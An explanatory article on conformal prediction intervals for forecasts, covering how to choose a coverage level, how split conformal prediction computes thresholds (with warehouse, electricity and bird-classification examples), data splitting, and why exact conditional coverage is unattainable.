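# Conformal prediction intervals for forecasts: how to choose a coverage level and what it means in practice

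## What a prediction interval is and what its coverage level states

A prediction interval is a range of values that should contain a future outcome with a stated probability, such as 90%. Forecasters use these intervals for sales, electricity loads, house prices and vote counts. Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that build the interval from a forecasting model's errors on earlier cases. It works with any forecasting model, from a simple average to a neural network, and the user has to choose only one number, the probability that the interval should contain the outcome.

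Suppose a warehouse manager has a forecast that customers will order 200 units of a product next week. To decide how much to stock, the manager also needs a range around this point forecast. If earlier forecasts for the product were seldom wrong by more than 10 units, the range is 190 to 210, and a stock of 210 will nearly always be enough. If they were often wrong by 80, the range is 120 to 280. A stock of 210 will then run out in many weeks, and the manager has to weigh the cost of holding 280 units against the cost of running out. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos write in *Prediction intervals*, a section of their forecasting textbook, that point forecasts "can be of almost no value" without such ranges.

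### Prediction intervals and confidence intervals

A prediction interval is a range for a future value, such as next week's demand, which the manager will know in seven days. A confidence interval, by contrast, is a range for an unknown fixed quantity, such as long-run average weekly demand, which nobody observes directly.

A prediction interval can be much wider than a confidence interval for the average. Suppose weekly demand follows a normal distribution around a steady average, with a known standard deviation of 30 units, and recorded demand averages 200. With 25 weeks of records, the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about 188 to 212, and the 95% prediction interval for next week runs from about 140 to 260. With 400 weeks of records, the confidence interval shrinks to about 197 to 203. The prediction interval barely changes (141 to 259), because longer records make the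 estimate of the average more precise but don't reduce the variation from week to week. A manager who mistook the confidence interval for a prediction interval and stocked 203 units would run out in almost half of all weeks.

Real forecasts carry more uncertainty than this. A blog post on the subject, freerangestats.info's *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016), lists five sources of error in a statistical forecast of a time series:

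- random variation in the individual outcomes;
- error in the estimated parameters of the model;
- doubt about the model's settings, such as how many past periods it uses;
- doubt whether the model was right for the historical data;
- doubt whether it will go on being right.

A confidence interval usually reflects only the error in the parameters. A prediction interval should ideally allow for all five sources of error, but the usual formulas do not. The freerangestats.info post *Forecast Combination* (2016) mentions a study in which intervals calculated to contain the outcome 95% of the time did so only 71% to 87% of the time. The 95% figure depended on the formula's assumptions, which the outcomes did not meet.

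Conformal prediction instead sets the interval's width from the forecasting model's errors on cases that were not used to fit it. Those errors already include the combined effects of random variation, badly estimated parameters and the wrong choice of model, so nobody has to model each source separately. But past errors are a guide to future ones only if conditions stay similar.

### The basic terms

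*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026), a textbook on the mathematics of the method, starts from a collection of labelled past cases. Each case has features, which are the information the forecaster may use, and a known outcome. For the warehouse, the features of a week might be the season, the price and the previous week's sales, and the outcome is the number of units ordered. The new case is unlabelled, meaning that only its features are available.

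The forecaster is any rule that turns features into a forecast. A nonconformity score measures how badly an outcome fits that forecast, and the simplest is the absolute error. If the forecast is 200, outcomes of 170 and 230 both have a score of 30. The calibration set consists of past cases with known outcomes that were not used to fit the forecaster. In the common split version of the method, the user sorts the scores from the calibration set, takes one near the top as the threshold, and includes in the interval every outcome whose score would be no higher. With a forecast of 200, a threshold of 45 units would give the manager an interval from 155 to 245. When the outcomes are categories, such as the species in a photograph, the same rule gives a set of labels.

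A miss is an outcome that falls outside its interval. The miscoverage level, written alpha, is the share of cases in which the user allows a miss, and the coverage level is 1 − alpha. Setting alpha to 0.1 therefore gives a 90% interval. If X is what the forecaster sees of the new case, Y its outcome and C(X) the interval, the aim is

P(Y lies in C(X)) ≥ 1 − alpha.

The coverage probability is an average over new cases and over the calibration sets that might have been drawn. It describes the procedure as a whole, so a 90% level does not guarantee 90% coverage on subsets such as stormy days or holiday weeks.

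For this inequality to hold, the past cases and the new one must be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint probability. Statisticians usually make the stronger assumption that cases are independent and identically distributed, so that each is a separate draw from one unchanging source. This implies exchangeability, but exchangeable cases can be dependent. Vovk (2025), in *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction*, gives the example of a random shuffle of the numbers from 1 to N. Every order is equally likely, so the sequence is exchangeable, but the draws are not independent because a 7 in first place rules out a 7 anywhere else.

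If the new case is exchangeable with the past ones, its score is equally likely to take any rank among all the scores. With 99 past scores, the chance that the new score exceeds them all is therefore at most 1 in 100. This holds whatever the distribution of the data and however poor the forecaster. Saunders, Gammerman and Vovk (1999) built their version of the method on this fact in *Transduction with Confidence and Credibility*.

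Weekly demand may well break the condition. If sales are growing, the latest week tends to be the highest, so the order of the weeks carries information. Vovk, citing the statistician Glenn Shafer, notes that Leibniz raised this objection in letters to Jacob Bernoulli, arguing that probabilities change because causes do. Later methods for time series address this problem.

### Coverage and width

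Users want prediction intervals that contain the outcome at the stated rate and are narrow. Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer, who wrote the first book on conformal prediction, call these properties validity and efficiency. On the book's website, they describe validity as automatic, given suitable data, and efficiency as the remaining goal.

A procedure can meet its coverage level without producing useful intervals. An interval from zero to infinity covers every week's demand but doesn't help the manager plan. A procedure that ignores the data can even achieve exactly 90% coverage by returning the whole number line with 90% probability and an empty set otherwise. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022) make the same point about nonconformity scores in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. If the score is random noise, the coverage guarantee still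 holds, but the prediction sets are random collections of labels, just large enough to satisfy it.

A higher coverage level puts the threshold further up the ranking of past errors, so with the same forecaster and score, raising the level can widen the interval but never narrow it. How much it widens depends on the data. Papadopoulos, Proedrou and colleagues measured this in *Inductive Confidence Machines for Regression* (2002), using 506 house values in Boston that ranged from about 5,000 to 50,000 dollars. They split the data at random 100 times, each time fitting on 382 houses, calibrating on 99 and testing on 25. Their forecaster was ridge regression, a form of least squares that keeps the coefficients small, and they ran it with several kernels, which determine the shapes of curve it can fit. The table gives their results for a polynomial kernel and a radial basis function (RBF) kernel,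 with the absolute error as the score.

| Coverage level | Median width, polynomial ($1,000) | Outcomes covered, polynomial | Median width, RBF ($1,000) | Outcomes covered, RBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.6 | 93.6% | 9.9 | 97.5% |
| 95% | 12.6 | 97.4% | 13.5 | 98.6% |
| 99% | 16.1 | 99.3% | 29.4 | 99.6% |

At 90% coverage, the two forecasters look almost equally good. Moving from 95% to 99% widens the polynomial interval by about 28% and more than doubles the RBF interval. With 99 calibration cases, the single largest calibration error sets the width of a 99% interval, so occasional large errors widen the interval greatly at that level but hardly at all at 90%. Both forecasters' intervals also covered more outcomes than the level required, especially at 90%, so some of the width was unnecessary.

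The other way to narrow an interval is to use a better forecaster or a better score. Papadopoulos and colleagues also tried dividing each error by an estimate of the forecast's likely accuracy for that house, so that houses that were easier to forecast got narrower intervals. For the polynomial kernel, this reduced the median width at 95% from 12.6 to 11.8 without lowering the stated coverage level.

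### Alpha is an input

The user has to choose alpha, because the method does not determine it. The same forecaster and calibration scores can produce an interval at 80%, 95% or any other level, and the coverage inequality holds for each alpha fixed in advance. The data determine how wide the interval has to be at a given level. The choice of level depends on information that is not in the data, such as how bad it would be for the warehouse to run out of stock or what an extra pallet costs to store.

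A user can also fix the range first and then find the highest coverage level at which it is valid, as Papadopoulos and colleagues point out. For example, a manager with shelf space for any demand between 150 and 250 units could use past forecast errors to calculate how much confidence to place in that range. This removes the need to choose alpha beforehand, but someone still has to decide whether the resulting level is high enough.

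### A short history

Statisticians had been constructing tolerance regions, which are closely related to conformal intervals, since the 1940s. Vovk traces conformal prediction itself to discussions with Alexander Gammerman and Vladimir Vapnik at Royal Holloway, University of London, in the summer of 1996. In 1998 the three published *Learning by Transduction*, which described a method that sorted cases into two classes and attached a degree of confidence to each prediction. A year later Saunders and colleagues based the method on p-values, which is now the standard approach. The p-value is the share of cases, including the new one, that are at least as strange as the new one would be under a proposed label. Both versions had to refit the model for every new case and every candidate label. In 2002 Papadopoulos and colleagues avoided this by splitting the data, so that the model needed to be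 fitted only once for all later predictions. Shafer coined the term "conformal predictor" in December 2003, while writing *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005) with Vovk and Gammerman. A group around the statisticians Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman later made the method popular in the United States. It began to spread to time series in about 2021, when *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) showed how to keep long-run coverage on target by adjusting the working alpha after every outcome.

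### Different names for the same number

Researchers from several traditions have written about these intervals without settling on a shared vocabulary. Their papers use various names, including the following.

| Source | Name for alpha | Name for 1 − alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Papadopoulos and colleagues | significance level | confidence level |
| Angelopoulos and Bates | error rate | user-specified probability |
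| Angelopoulos and colleagues | error level | target level, nominal level |
| Gibbs and Candès | target coverage level | target level |

Gibbs and Candès use the term in the way most likely to mislead. They call alpha the "target coverage level" but in the same sentence aim to cover the outcome at least 100(1 − alpha)% of the time. Read literally, a target coverage level of 0.1 would mean that the interval misses the outcome nine times in ten. A few pages later, in a chart of stock market volatility, the target level is instead 1 − alpha = 0.9, though the mathematics is consistent throughout.

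Alpha and "confidence" can also be confusing in older papers. Saunders et al. and Papadopoulos et al. use alpha for the nonconformity scores, and Papadopoulos et al. write the miscoverage level as delta. In the papers of 1998 and 1999, the algorithm calculated "confidence" for each prediction, whereas the "confidence level" in the 2002 paper is a figure that the user sets before seeing any interval.

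The size of the number usually shows whether it is a coverage level or a miscoverage level. Hardly anyone wants an interval that misses more often than it covers, so 0.9 or 0.95 is almost certainly the coverage level, and 0.1 or 0.05 the miscoverage level, alpha. It is worth checking which of the two a program uses before running it, because entering 0.9 as alpha produces a 10% interval.

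## How split conformal prediction builds an interval

Split conformal prediction, the version outlined in the previous section, has six steps:

1. Divide the past cases into a fitting set and a calibration set of n cases.
2. Fit the forecaster on the fitting set only.
3. Calculate the nonconformity score of each calibration case, for example its absolute error.
4. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest.
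5. Calculate k = ceil((n + 1)(1 − alpha)), where ceil means rounding up to a whole number. The threshold q is the kth smallest score. If k is larger than n, q is infinite.
6. For a new case, include every outcome whose score would be no higher than q.

The calibration cases have to be separate because a forecaster's errors on the cases used to fit it tend to be smaller than its errors on new cases. Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, warn that intervals calculated from those smaller errors can cover far fewer outcomes than the stated level. In the extreme case, a forecaster that memorises past weeks has errors of zero on them, so the interval would have no width.

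### An example with 19 past errors

Suppose that the warehouse manager's forecast for next week is 200 units and that there are 19 calibration weeks. The sorted absolute errors are:

1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10, 12, 14, 16, 19, 22, 26, 31, 38, 47, 70.

For a 90% interval, k = ceil(20 × 0.9) = 18. The 18th error is 47, so the interval runs from 153 to 247. The same list gives an interval at any other level.

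| Coverage level | Rank k | Half-width (q) | Interval | Full width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 12 | 188 to 212 | 24 |
| 80% | 16 | 31 | 169 to 231 | 62 |
| 90% | 18 | 47 | 153 to 247 | 94 |
| 95% | 19 | 70 | 130 to 270 | 140 |
| 99% | 20 | infinite | every value | infinite |

Each extra percentage point of coverage widens the interval more than the one before. Between 50% and 80% coverage, a point adds about 1.3 units to the width. Between 80% and 90% it adds 3.2 units, and between 90% and 95% it adds 9.2. Widths always grow faster at high coverage levels when large errors are rare, but these errors have an unusually long tail. The 95% interval is 49% wider than the 90% interval, compared with about 19% if the errors followed a normal distribution.

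The width of the 95% interval also depends only on the error in the worst week. If that error had been 170 instead of 70, the 95% interval would run from 30 to 370, while the 90% interval would not change. At 99%, the formula gives the 20th of 19 errors, which does not exist, so the interval has to include every possible value. The next section gives the smallest calibration set for each level.

With so few errors, the manager can only choose between levels five points apart. Requesting 92% gives k = ceil(18.4) = 19, so the interval is the same as for 95%.

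### Why the coverage is at least 1 − alpha

When next week is over, the manager can add its error to the other 19. If the 20 weeks are exchangeable and no two errors are equal, the new error has a 1/20 chance of taking each rank from smallest to largest.

Next week's demand falls inside the 90% interval if its forecast error is no larger than the 18th smallest of the original 19 errors. This happens when the new error is among the 18 smallest of all 20, so the probability is 18/20, or 90%.

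With n calibration cases, the same argument gives a coverage of k/(n + 1). Because k is (n + 1)(1 − alpha) rounded up, it is at least that number and exceeds it by less than 1. Dividing by n + 1 gives

1 − alpha ≤ P(Y lies in C(X)) ≤ 1 − alpha + 1/(n + 1).

The lower bound on coverage comes from Vovk and his co-workers, and Lei and colleagues added the upper bound. Coverage can exceed the stated level by up to 5 percentage points with 19 calibration cases, and by up to 0.1 points with 999.

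The upper bound on coverage fails if scores can tie. Suppose a forecaster is always exactly 5 units too high or too low. The threshold is then 5 at every level the calibration set can support, so even a 50% interval contains every outcome. Ties never reduce coverage below the stated level, and breaking them at random restores the upper bound.

Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the intervals are valid if the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable with one another once the forecaster is fixed. The fitting set does not have to resemble these cases, so the manager could use a forecaster fitted on another warehouse's sales and still get valid intervals, though they would probably be wide.

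### Why the formula has n + 1

The formula uses n + 1 because the new case takes a place in the ranking too. Suppose the manager had 20 calibration weeks and used the 18th-smallest error as the threshold because 18 is 90% of 20. The new error would be one of 21, so the coverage would be 18/21, or 85.7%. The formula instead gives k = ceil(21 × 0.9) = 19, for coverage of 19/21, or 90.5%.

Angelopoulos and colleagues give an equivalent rule that counts the new case as a miss in advance. In the 19-error example, a threshold of 47 leaves out one calibration week, the one with an error of 70. Counting the new week as a miss makes 2 misses in 20, which is the 10% that the manager allows. A threshold of 70 leaves out no calibration week but still gives 1 miss in 20, or 5%, which is more than the 1% that a 99% interval allows.

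Quantile functions in statistical software do not always return the kth score. The Python code in Angelopoulos and Bates's tutorial calls the quantile function from the numerical library NumPy with the option "higher". For the 19 errors at 90%, it returns 70 instead of 47, because NumPy counts positions differently and then rounds up. The resulting interval is still valid but wider than necessary, though the difference is negligible with a thousand calibration cases. Sorting the scores and picking the kth avoids the problem.

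### How the score shapes the interval

The proof uses only the ranks of the scores, so it holds for any score fixed before the user looks at the calibration outcomes. But the choice of score determines where the interval is wide and where it is narrow, and Angelopoulos and colleagues consider it the most important decision in applying the method.

Using **absolute error** as the score gives every forecast an interval of the same width. *Calibrated Conformal Prediction Intervals for Microphysical Process Rates* (2026) points out that this makes sense only if errors are about equally spread for all inputs. Suppose the manager's five largest errors (26, 31, 38, 47 and 70) all came from holiday weeks. A half-width of 47 is then more than twice the largest error in any ordinary week, but too small for one holiday week in five.

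**Error divided by predicted spread** is the score Papadopoulos and colleagues used to narrow their intervals for house values. Suppose a second model, fitted to predict the size of the error, gives a spread of 10 units for ordinary weeks and 30 for holiday weeks. An error of 22 in an ordinary week then has a score of 2.2, and the holiday error of 70 has a score of about 2.3. These are the two highest of the 19 scores, so the threshold for a 90% interval, the 18th lowest score, is 2.2. The half-width for a new week is 2.2 times its predicted spread, which is 22 units in an ordinary week and 66 in a holiday week. The average half-width over the 19 weeks falls from 47 to about 34, with the same stated coverage.

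The gain depends on how well the second model predicts the size of the error. Angelopoulos and Bates caution that such models are often poor in practice. They also note that a measure of spread such as the standard deviation may not be closely related to the quantiles that determine a 90% or 99% interval. They usually prefer to estimate the quantiles directly.

**Conformalized quantile regression.** Romano and colleagues introduced this method in a 2019 paper of the same name. Quantile regression estimates a value that the outcome for given features will stay below with a chosen probability, whereas ordinary regression estimates the average outcome. To fit the 95% quantile, the software penalises each estimate by 0.95 for every unit the outcome is above it and by 0.05 for every unit the outcome is below it. The average penalty is lowest when 95% of outcomes lie below the estimate.

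For a 90% interval, the user fits the 5% and 95% quantiles. The range between them should already cover about 90% of outcomes, but the fitted quantiles may be wrong, so the calibration step corrects them. If the fitted quantiles are L and U, the score of an outcome y is

max(L − y, y − U).

The score is the distance from y to the nearer end of the range, with a minus sign if y lies inside. Suppose next week's quantiles are 170 and 245. Demand of 250 would score 5, and demand of 240 would score −5. The user finds the threshold from the calibration scores as before, subtracts it from the lower quantile and adds it to the upper one. If the 18th of the 19 scores is 8, the interval becomes 162 to 253. If that score is −3, the original range was too wide, and the interval shrinks to 173 to 242.

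The interval can therefore be wide for some weeks and narrow for others, and it can extend further above the central forecast than below it. *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods* (Sesia and Candès, 2019) compares Romano and colleagues' method with another way of combining quantile regression and conformal prediction. On simulated and real data, Romano and colleagues' method typically produced narrower intervals.

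Conformalized quantile regression is less convenient for a user who has not yet chosen a coverage level. With absolute errors, one sorted list gives the interval at every level, as in the table above, but quantile regression needs different quantiles for each alpha. A user who moves from 90% to 99% should fit the 0.5% and 99.5% quantiles, because widening a 90% range by the same amount everywhere would lose some of the benefit of quantile regression. Angelopoulos and Bates therefore recommend quantile regression especially when alpha is known in advance.

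Signed errors allow separate margins above and below the forecast, whereas absolute errors treat demand on either side alike. The user allows a miscoverage of alpha/2 on each side. The upper margin is the value of rank ceil((n + 1)(1 − alpha/2)) among the sorted values of outcome minus forecast, and the lower margin is the value of the same rank among the sorted values of forecast minus outcome.

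Suppose that demand exceeded the forecast in all five of the holiday weeks, and that the largest error in the other direction was 22. For a 90% interval with 19 weeks, the rank is ceil(20 × 0.95) = 19, so each margin is the largest error on its side. The interval runs from 178 to 270. It is about as wide as the absolute-error interval of 153 to 247, but it is higher because the large errors occurred when demand exceeded the forecast.

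The guarantee is also stronger, because demand above the upper end and demand below the lower end each have a probability of at most 5%. With an absolute-error interval, the misses can all fall on one side. In the example, the only calibration week outside that interval was one in which the warehouse would have run out of stock. A manager worried only about running out can put all of alpha in the upper tail, which at 90% gives an upper limit of 247 and no lower limit.

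Splitting alpha between the tails takes more data. A 95% interval with signed errors needs rank ceil(20 × 0.975) = 20 on each side, so 19 weeks are no longer enough. In *On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction*, Das, Yaghooti and colleagues (2026) find that the possible excess coverage also doubles, from 1/(n + 1) to 2/(n + 1), but that signed errors often still have an advantage, mainly when the forecaster is biased. If forecasts are consistently about 20 units too low, a signed-error interval shifts upwards, while an absolute-error interval has to reach up to the outcomes and then extends just as far down, where few outcomes fall.

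### When the outcome is a label

Suppose a classifier estimates the probability that a bird in a photograph is a blackbird, a starling or a crow. A common score is 1 minus the estimated probability of the true label, so if the classifier gives the correct label "starling" a probability of 0.30, the score is 0.70. If the threshold is 0.75, the prediction set for a new photograph contains every label with an estimated probability of at least 0.25.

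| Photograph | Blackbird | Starling | Crow | Set at threshold 0.75 | Set at threshold 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | blackbird | blackbird |
| B | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.08 | blackbird, starling | empty |
| C | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.31 | all three | empty |

The prediction set contains every label when all the probabilities reach the cut-off, as they do for photograph C at a threshold of 0.75. It also contains every label, for any photograph, when the calibration set is too small for the coverage level, because the threshold is then infinite.

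The set is empty when no label reaches the cut-off. At a threshold of 0.30, a label needs a probability of at least 0.70, and no label for photograph B or C is that probable. Empty sets tend to occur with accurate classifiers. If the most probable label is right 97% of the time, sets of one label each would cover 97% of photographs. The upper bound keeps the coverage of a 90% set close to 90%, so some photographs must have an empty set. An empty set does not mean that the bird belongs to none of the three species. The user can either choose a higher coverage level or always include the most probable label, which never lowers coverage.

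Angelopoulos and Bates explain that sets built from this score have the smallest average size, but tend to cover too few of the hard cases and too many of the easy ones. They describe an alternative, adaptive prediction sets, which uses all the probabilities. The score is the total probability of the labels from the most probable down to the true one. If photograph B shows a starling, its score is 0.62 + 0.30 = 0.92. For a new photograph, the user adds labels to the set, starting with the most probable, until their total probability reaches the threshold. The set includes the label that brings the total to the threshold, so it always has at least one member.

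### How much data to hold out

A larger fitting set usually makes the forecaster more accurate, which narrows the interval. A larger calibration set makes the threshold more stable, so coverage varies less from one calibration set to another. A half-and-half split is a common compromise. Lei and colleagues used it for simplicity, but noted that a complex forecaster may need more than half the data.

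Das and colleagues worked out which split gives the narrowest intervals on average. In their analysis, the calibration set's contribution to the excess width shrinks in proportion to 1/n. As the fitting set grows, the forecaster's contribution shrinks at the same rate for linear regression, so the two sets should be similar in size. It shrinks more slowly for more flexible forecasters. Kernel regression, for example, forecasts from a weighted average of similar past cases. With five features, its contribution shrinks only in proportion to the fitting set's size to the power −4/9, so most of the data should go into fitting.

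They checked this with simulations at a 90% coverage level, repeating each split 1,000 times. The shares below gave the narrowest intervals. For the flexible forecasters, these shares are estimates scaled up from smaller samples, and they agree closely with the full results.

| Forecaster and data | Total cases | Share for fitting | Calibration cases left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, simulated | 100 to 2,000 | about 50% | 50 to 1,000 |
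| Kernel regression, simulated | 2,000 | about 91% | about 180 |
| Neural network, simulated | 2,000 | about 93% | about 140 |
| Neural network, strength of concrete | 824 | about 88% | about 99 |

These shares minimise the average width at 90% coverage and may not suit other levels. A user who wants a high coverage level should check that the calibration set has enough cases before choosing the shares.

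Users can also compare several splits on their own data. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Prediction of Randomly-Timed Biomarker Trajectories with Conformal Bands* (2025) reports such a comparison for forecasts of the volume of two brain structures. The researchers set aside between 1% and 30% of the training data for calibration, at levels of 90%, 95% and 99%, and measured coverage and interval width on other cases. They chose 20%, or 414 people, because it reached the stated coverage without making the intervals too wide. The comparison needs separate cases, as in this study, because picking the split that looks best on the calibration set would undo the separation the proof depends on.

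### Splitting forecasts in time order

When the cases are exchangeable, a random split is fine. For a time series, most researchers fit on the earlier periods and calibrate on the later ones. Sabashvili (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting*, argues that this is necessary to prevent leakage, where information from the calibration period reaches the forecaster. With a random split, the manager's forecaster might learn from the weeks just before and after a calibration week. A real forecast can't use data from the following week, so the calibration errors may be too small.

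Simulations in *Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series* (2022) are consistent with this. Across 500 runs on series with correlated noise, random splits gave markedly narrower intervals than splits in time order, but those intervals covered slightly fewer outcomes.

*Conformal Prediction Bands for Two-Dimensional Functional Time Series* (2022) splits the data at random because a split in time order can give badly biased results if the fitting set is very small, or if the fitting and calibration periods differ in trend or season. For instance, a manager who calibrates only on the summer months learns little about errors in December. This is a good reason to calibrate on a full year where possible, but a weaker reason to split at random. A forecaster that performs badly when conditions change will also do so in use, and calibrating in time order at least reveals the problem.

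Forecasts usually become less accurate further ahead, so a 12-week interval built from the errors of one-week forecasts would be too narrow. Sabashvili describes the usual solution, which is to keep a separate list of errors for each forecast horizon and take a threshold from each list.

Splitting in time order does not make the weeks exchangeable. The first calibration weeks come right after the fitting period, so they may depend strongly on the data used to fit the forecaster, as *Predictive inference for time series* (2025) notes. Conditions may also change after calibration. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a website whose forecaster is calibrated on data from January to November. On 1 December a viral video permanently triples the site's traffic, and the earlier errors no longer indicate how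 wrong the forecasts will be. A later section covers methods that update or reweight the calibration set in response to such changes.

### Full and cross-validated versions

Full conformal prediction, the original version of the method, holds no data out. To decide whether demand of 230 belongs in the interval, the manager would add next week to the records as if its demand had been 230, refit the forecaster on all the weeks, and keep 230 if next week's error is among the k smallest. The manager would repeat this for every other candidate value. The intervals are generally narrower than with a split, according to *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022), because every case helps to fit the forecaster. But the fitting procedure must give the same result whatever the order of the cases. The method also takes a lot of computation. With 200 candidate values,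 a single interval takes 200 fits, although shortcuts exist for some simple forecasters such as linear regression.

As a compromise, cross-validated versions fit the forecaster several times, leaving out a different part of the data each time, and collect the errors on the parts left out. The Python library MAPIE offers this alongside the ordinary split, according to its *Conformal Prediction* page. The simplest variant, the jackknife, leaves out one case at a time. It often gives narrower intervals than a split, but Lei and colleagues stress that its coverage is not guaranteed without further assumptions about the forecaster. They also recommend a single split over running the split method several times and keeping only the values that all the intervals share. With several splits, each interval needs a higher coverage level to preserve the overall guarantee, which usually makes the final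 interval wider.

Many papers call split conformal prediction "inductive" and full conformal prediction "transductive". Some reviews swap these labels, such as Stocker and colleagues' review, which uses "Full (or Inductive)" and "Split (or Transductive)". Readers can tell which method a paper uses by checking how often the forecaster is fitted, since the split method fits it once and the full method refits it for every candidate value.

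## What the coverage level guarantees and what it leaves open

A coverage level of 90% is an average over new cases and calibration sets, and it applies to one outcome at a time. Intervals can therefore meet that level and still miss the outcome often in particular conditions, and a series of twelve intervals may rarely contain all twelve outcomes.

### Coverage in different conditions

Suppose an electricity company forecasts each day's load, and that 80% of days are calm and 20% are stormy. Its intervals contain the outcome on 99% of calm days but on only 54% of stormy days. Their overall coverage is

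0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 54% = 90%.

The intervals meet their stated coverage level overall, but on stormy days they contain the actual value only slightly more than half the time. Stormy days account for 92% of all misses.

The 90% is marginal coverage, the average over all days. The 99% and 54% are conditional coverage, the coverage within one kind of case. These two differ because the method applies a single threshold to days with very different errors. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that if errors had about the same spread on both kinds of day, ordinary split conformal prediction would come close to 90% coverage on each.

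*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) describes a method that misses 10% of the time for men and never for women. If the two groups are equally large, the overall miss rate is 5%, but the men's intervals miss twice as often as stated and the women's are wider than they need to be. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug should lower their blood pressure. These ranges could have 95% marginal coverage and be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as such patients are rare and the ranges for older patients hold more than 95% of the time.

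### Why exact conditional coverage is out of reach

A patient would prefer a range that holds 95% of the time for people with exactly their own features. In symbols, the aim would be

P(Y lies in C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − alpha

for practically every x, whatever the distribution of the data. Vovk proved in 2012 that no useful method can guarantee this when the features are continuous, and Lei and Wasserman published a similar result in 2014. Any method with such a guarantee must produce intervals that are infinitely long on average.

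The electricity company example can illustrate a short proof by Angelopoulos and colleagues. Suppose the only feature is temperature, measured so finely that no value ever repeats. Tomorrow's forecast temperature is 17.2836 degrees, and loads near that temperature are always close to 500 megawatts.

1. Imagine a second world that differs from the real one in a single respect. On one day in ten million, the temperature is exactly 17.2836 degrees and the load is 5,000 megawatts.
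2. In that world, a day with exactly this temperature always has a load of 5,000. A method with 90% conditional coverage must therefore include 5,000 in its interval for this temperature at least 90% of the time.
3. A record of 1,000 days from the second world has a 99.99% chance of containing no such day. It then looks just like a record from the real world, so the method must give the same interval in both.
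4. The method must therefore include 5,000 at least 89.99% of the time in the real world too. Making the odd day rarer still brings this figure as close to 90% as desired.

The same argument works for a load of 50,000 megawatts or any other value, so every possible load has at least a 90% chance of being in the interval. Such an interval is no better than the procedure in the first section that ignores the data and returns the whole number line 90% of the time. Vovk shows that when the outcome is a label, each label must be in the set with probability at least 1 − alpha. A 90% set for three bird species would then contain at least 2.7 labels on average.

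A method that guarantees conditional coverage for every distribution gives uninformative intervals whenever the features are continuous, even if the distribution is smooth and simple. To get useful intervals, the user has to add an assumption or accept a weaker guarantee. For example, if the distribution of loads changes smoothly with temperature, some methods have conditional coverage that approaches the stated level as the data grow, but nobody can check from a finite record that the assumption holds.

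Barber and colleagues examined a weaker guarantee of 95% coverage in every possible subgroup that makes up at least 10% of cases. Using 99.5% intervals for everyone achieves this. These intervals miss at most 0.5% of all cases, so even if every miss fell in one subgroup containing 10% of cases, the miss rate there would be at most 0.5/10, or 5%. Barber and colleagues proved that, with continuous features, no method can do essentially better on average width.

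The reason is that if no two cases have the same features, any collection of cases can be defined as a subgroup by its features, including the 10% that are hardest to predict. If all the misses fall in that 10%, guaranteeing 95% coverage there allows misses in at most 0.5% of all cases, which means 99.5% coverage overall. With normally distributed errors, a 99.5% interval is about 43% wider than a 95% interval, and it needs at least 199 calibration cases instead of 19.

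### Separate calibration for each group

Users can get a useful coverage guarantee for each of a limited number of groups that they define in advance, such as calm and stormy days. They divide the calibration cases by group and calculate a threshold for each group from its own scores. A new stormy day gets the stormy-day threshold. Cases within a group are still exchangeable, so the proof for split conformal prediction applies to each group. Papers often call this Mondrian conformal prediction.

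The warehouse's 19 calibration weeks, in which the five largest errors came from holiday weeks, show the benefit and the cost.

| Calibration weeks | Number | Half-width at 80% | Half-width at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weeks together | 19 | 31 | 47 |
| Ordinary weeks | 14 | 16 | 22 |
| Holiday weeks | 5 | 70 | infinite |

The 80% interval calibrated on all 19 weeks covers all 14 ordinary weeks but only two of the five holiday weeks. With separate thresholds for ordinary and holiday weeks, the interval for an ordinary week narrows to 184–216, and the interval for a holiday week widens to 130–270. The average half-width over the 19 weeks is about 30 units, slightly less than with a single threshold.

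At 90%, however, five holiday weeks are too few for a finite interval, and the manager would need at least nine. Dividing the data into more groups increases the total needed. Separate 95% intervals for weekdays and weekends in each calendar month would take 24 groups of at least 19 days, or 456 days in all. With only 19 days in a group, the largest error would set that group's threshold.

The user has to define the groups without looking at the calibration outcomes. A manager who put every week with a large error into an "unusual" group would not know in advance which group next week belonged to. Groups based on the calendar, the weather forecast or the fitting set avoid this problem.

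Separate thresholds also allow a different coverage level for each group. Vovk mentions spam filters, where losing a genuine email usually does much more harm than letting a spam message through. Here the groups are the true labels, so the user compares each candidate label's score only with calibration cases that had that label. This guarantees coverage for each label and so limits each kind of mistake separately. A rare label causes the same difficulty as a rare holiday. With fewer than nine calibration photographs of crows, for example, every 90% prediction set must include "crow", whichever bird is pictured.

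Groups can also overlap. A week may be both a holiday week and a summer week, and the manager may want 90% coverage for both groups. Barber and colleagues calculate a threshold, at a slightly raised level, for every sufficiently large group that contains the new case, and use the highest threshold. This works well if the collection of groups is simple compared with the amount of data. They measure its complexity by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the groups can divide in every possible way. The VC dimension of all circular neighbourhoods on a map is three. If the VC dimension is more than about twice the number of cases, the intervals can be no better than the 99.5% solution.

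### Localized methods

Dividing days into calm and stormy treats a light gale and a hurricane alike. Localized conformal prediction, which Guan proposed in 2023, gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new one. For a day with a forecast wind speed of 60 kilometres an hour, errors from days at 55 or 65 would count heavily and errors from still days hardly at all. The method also adjusts the level to preserve marginal coverage.

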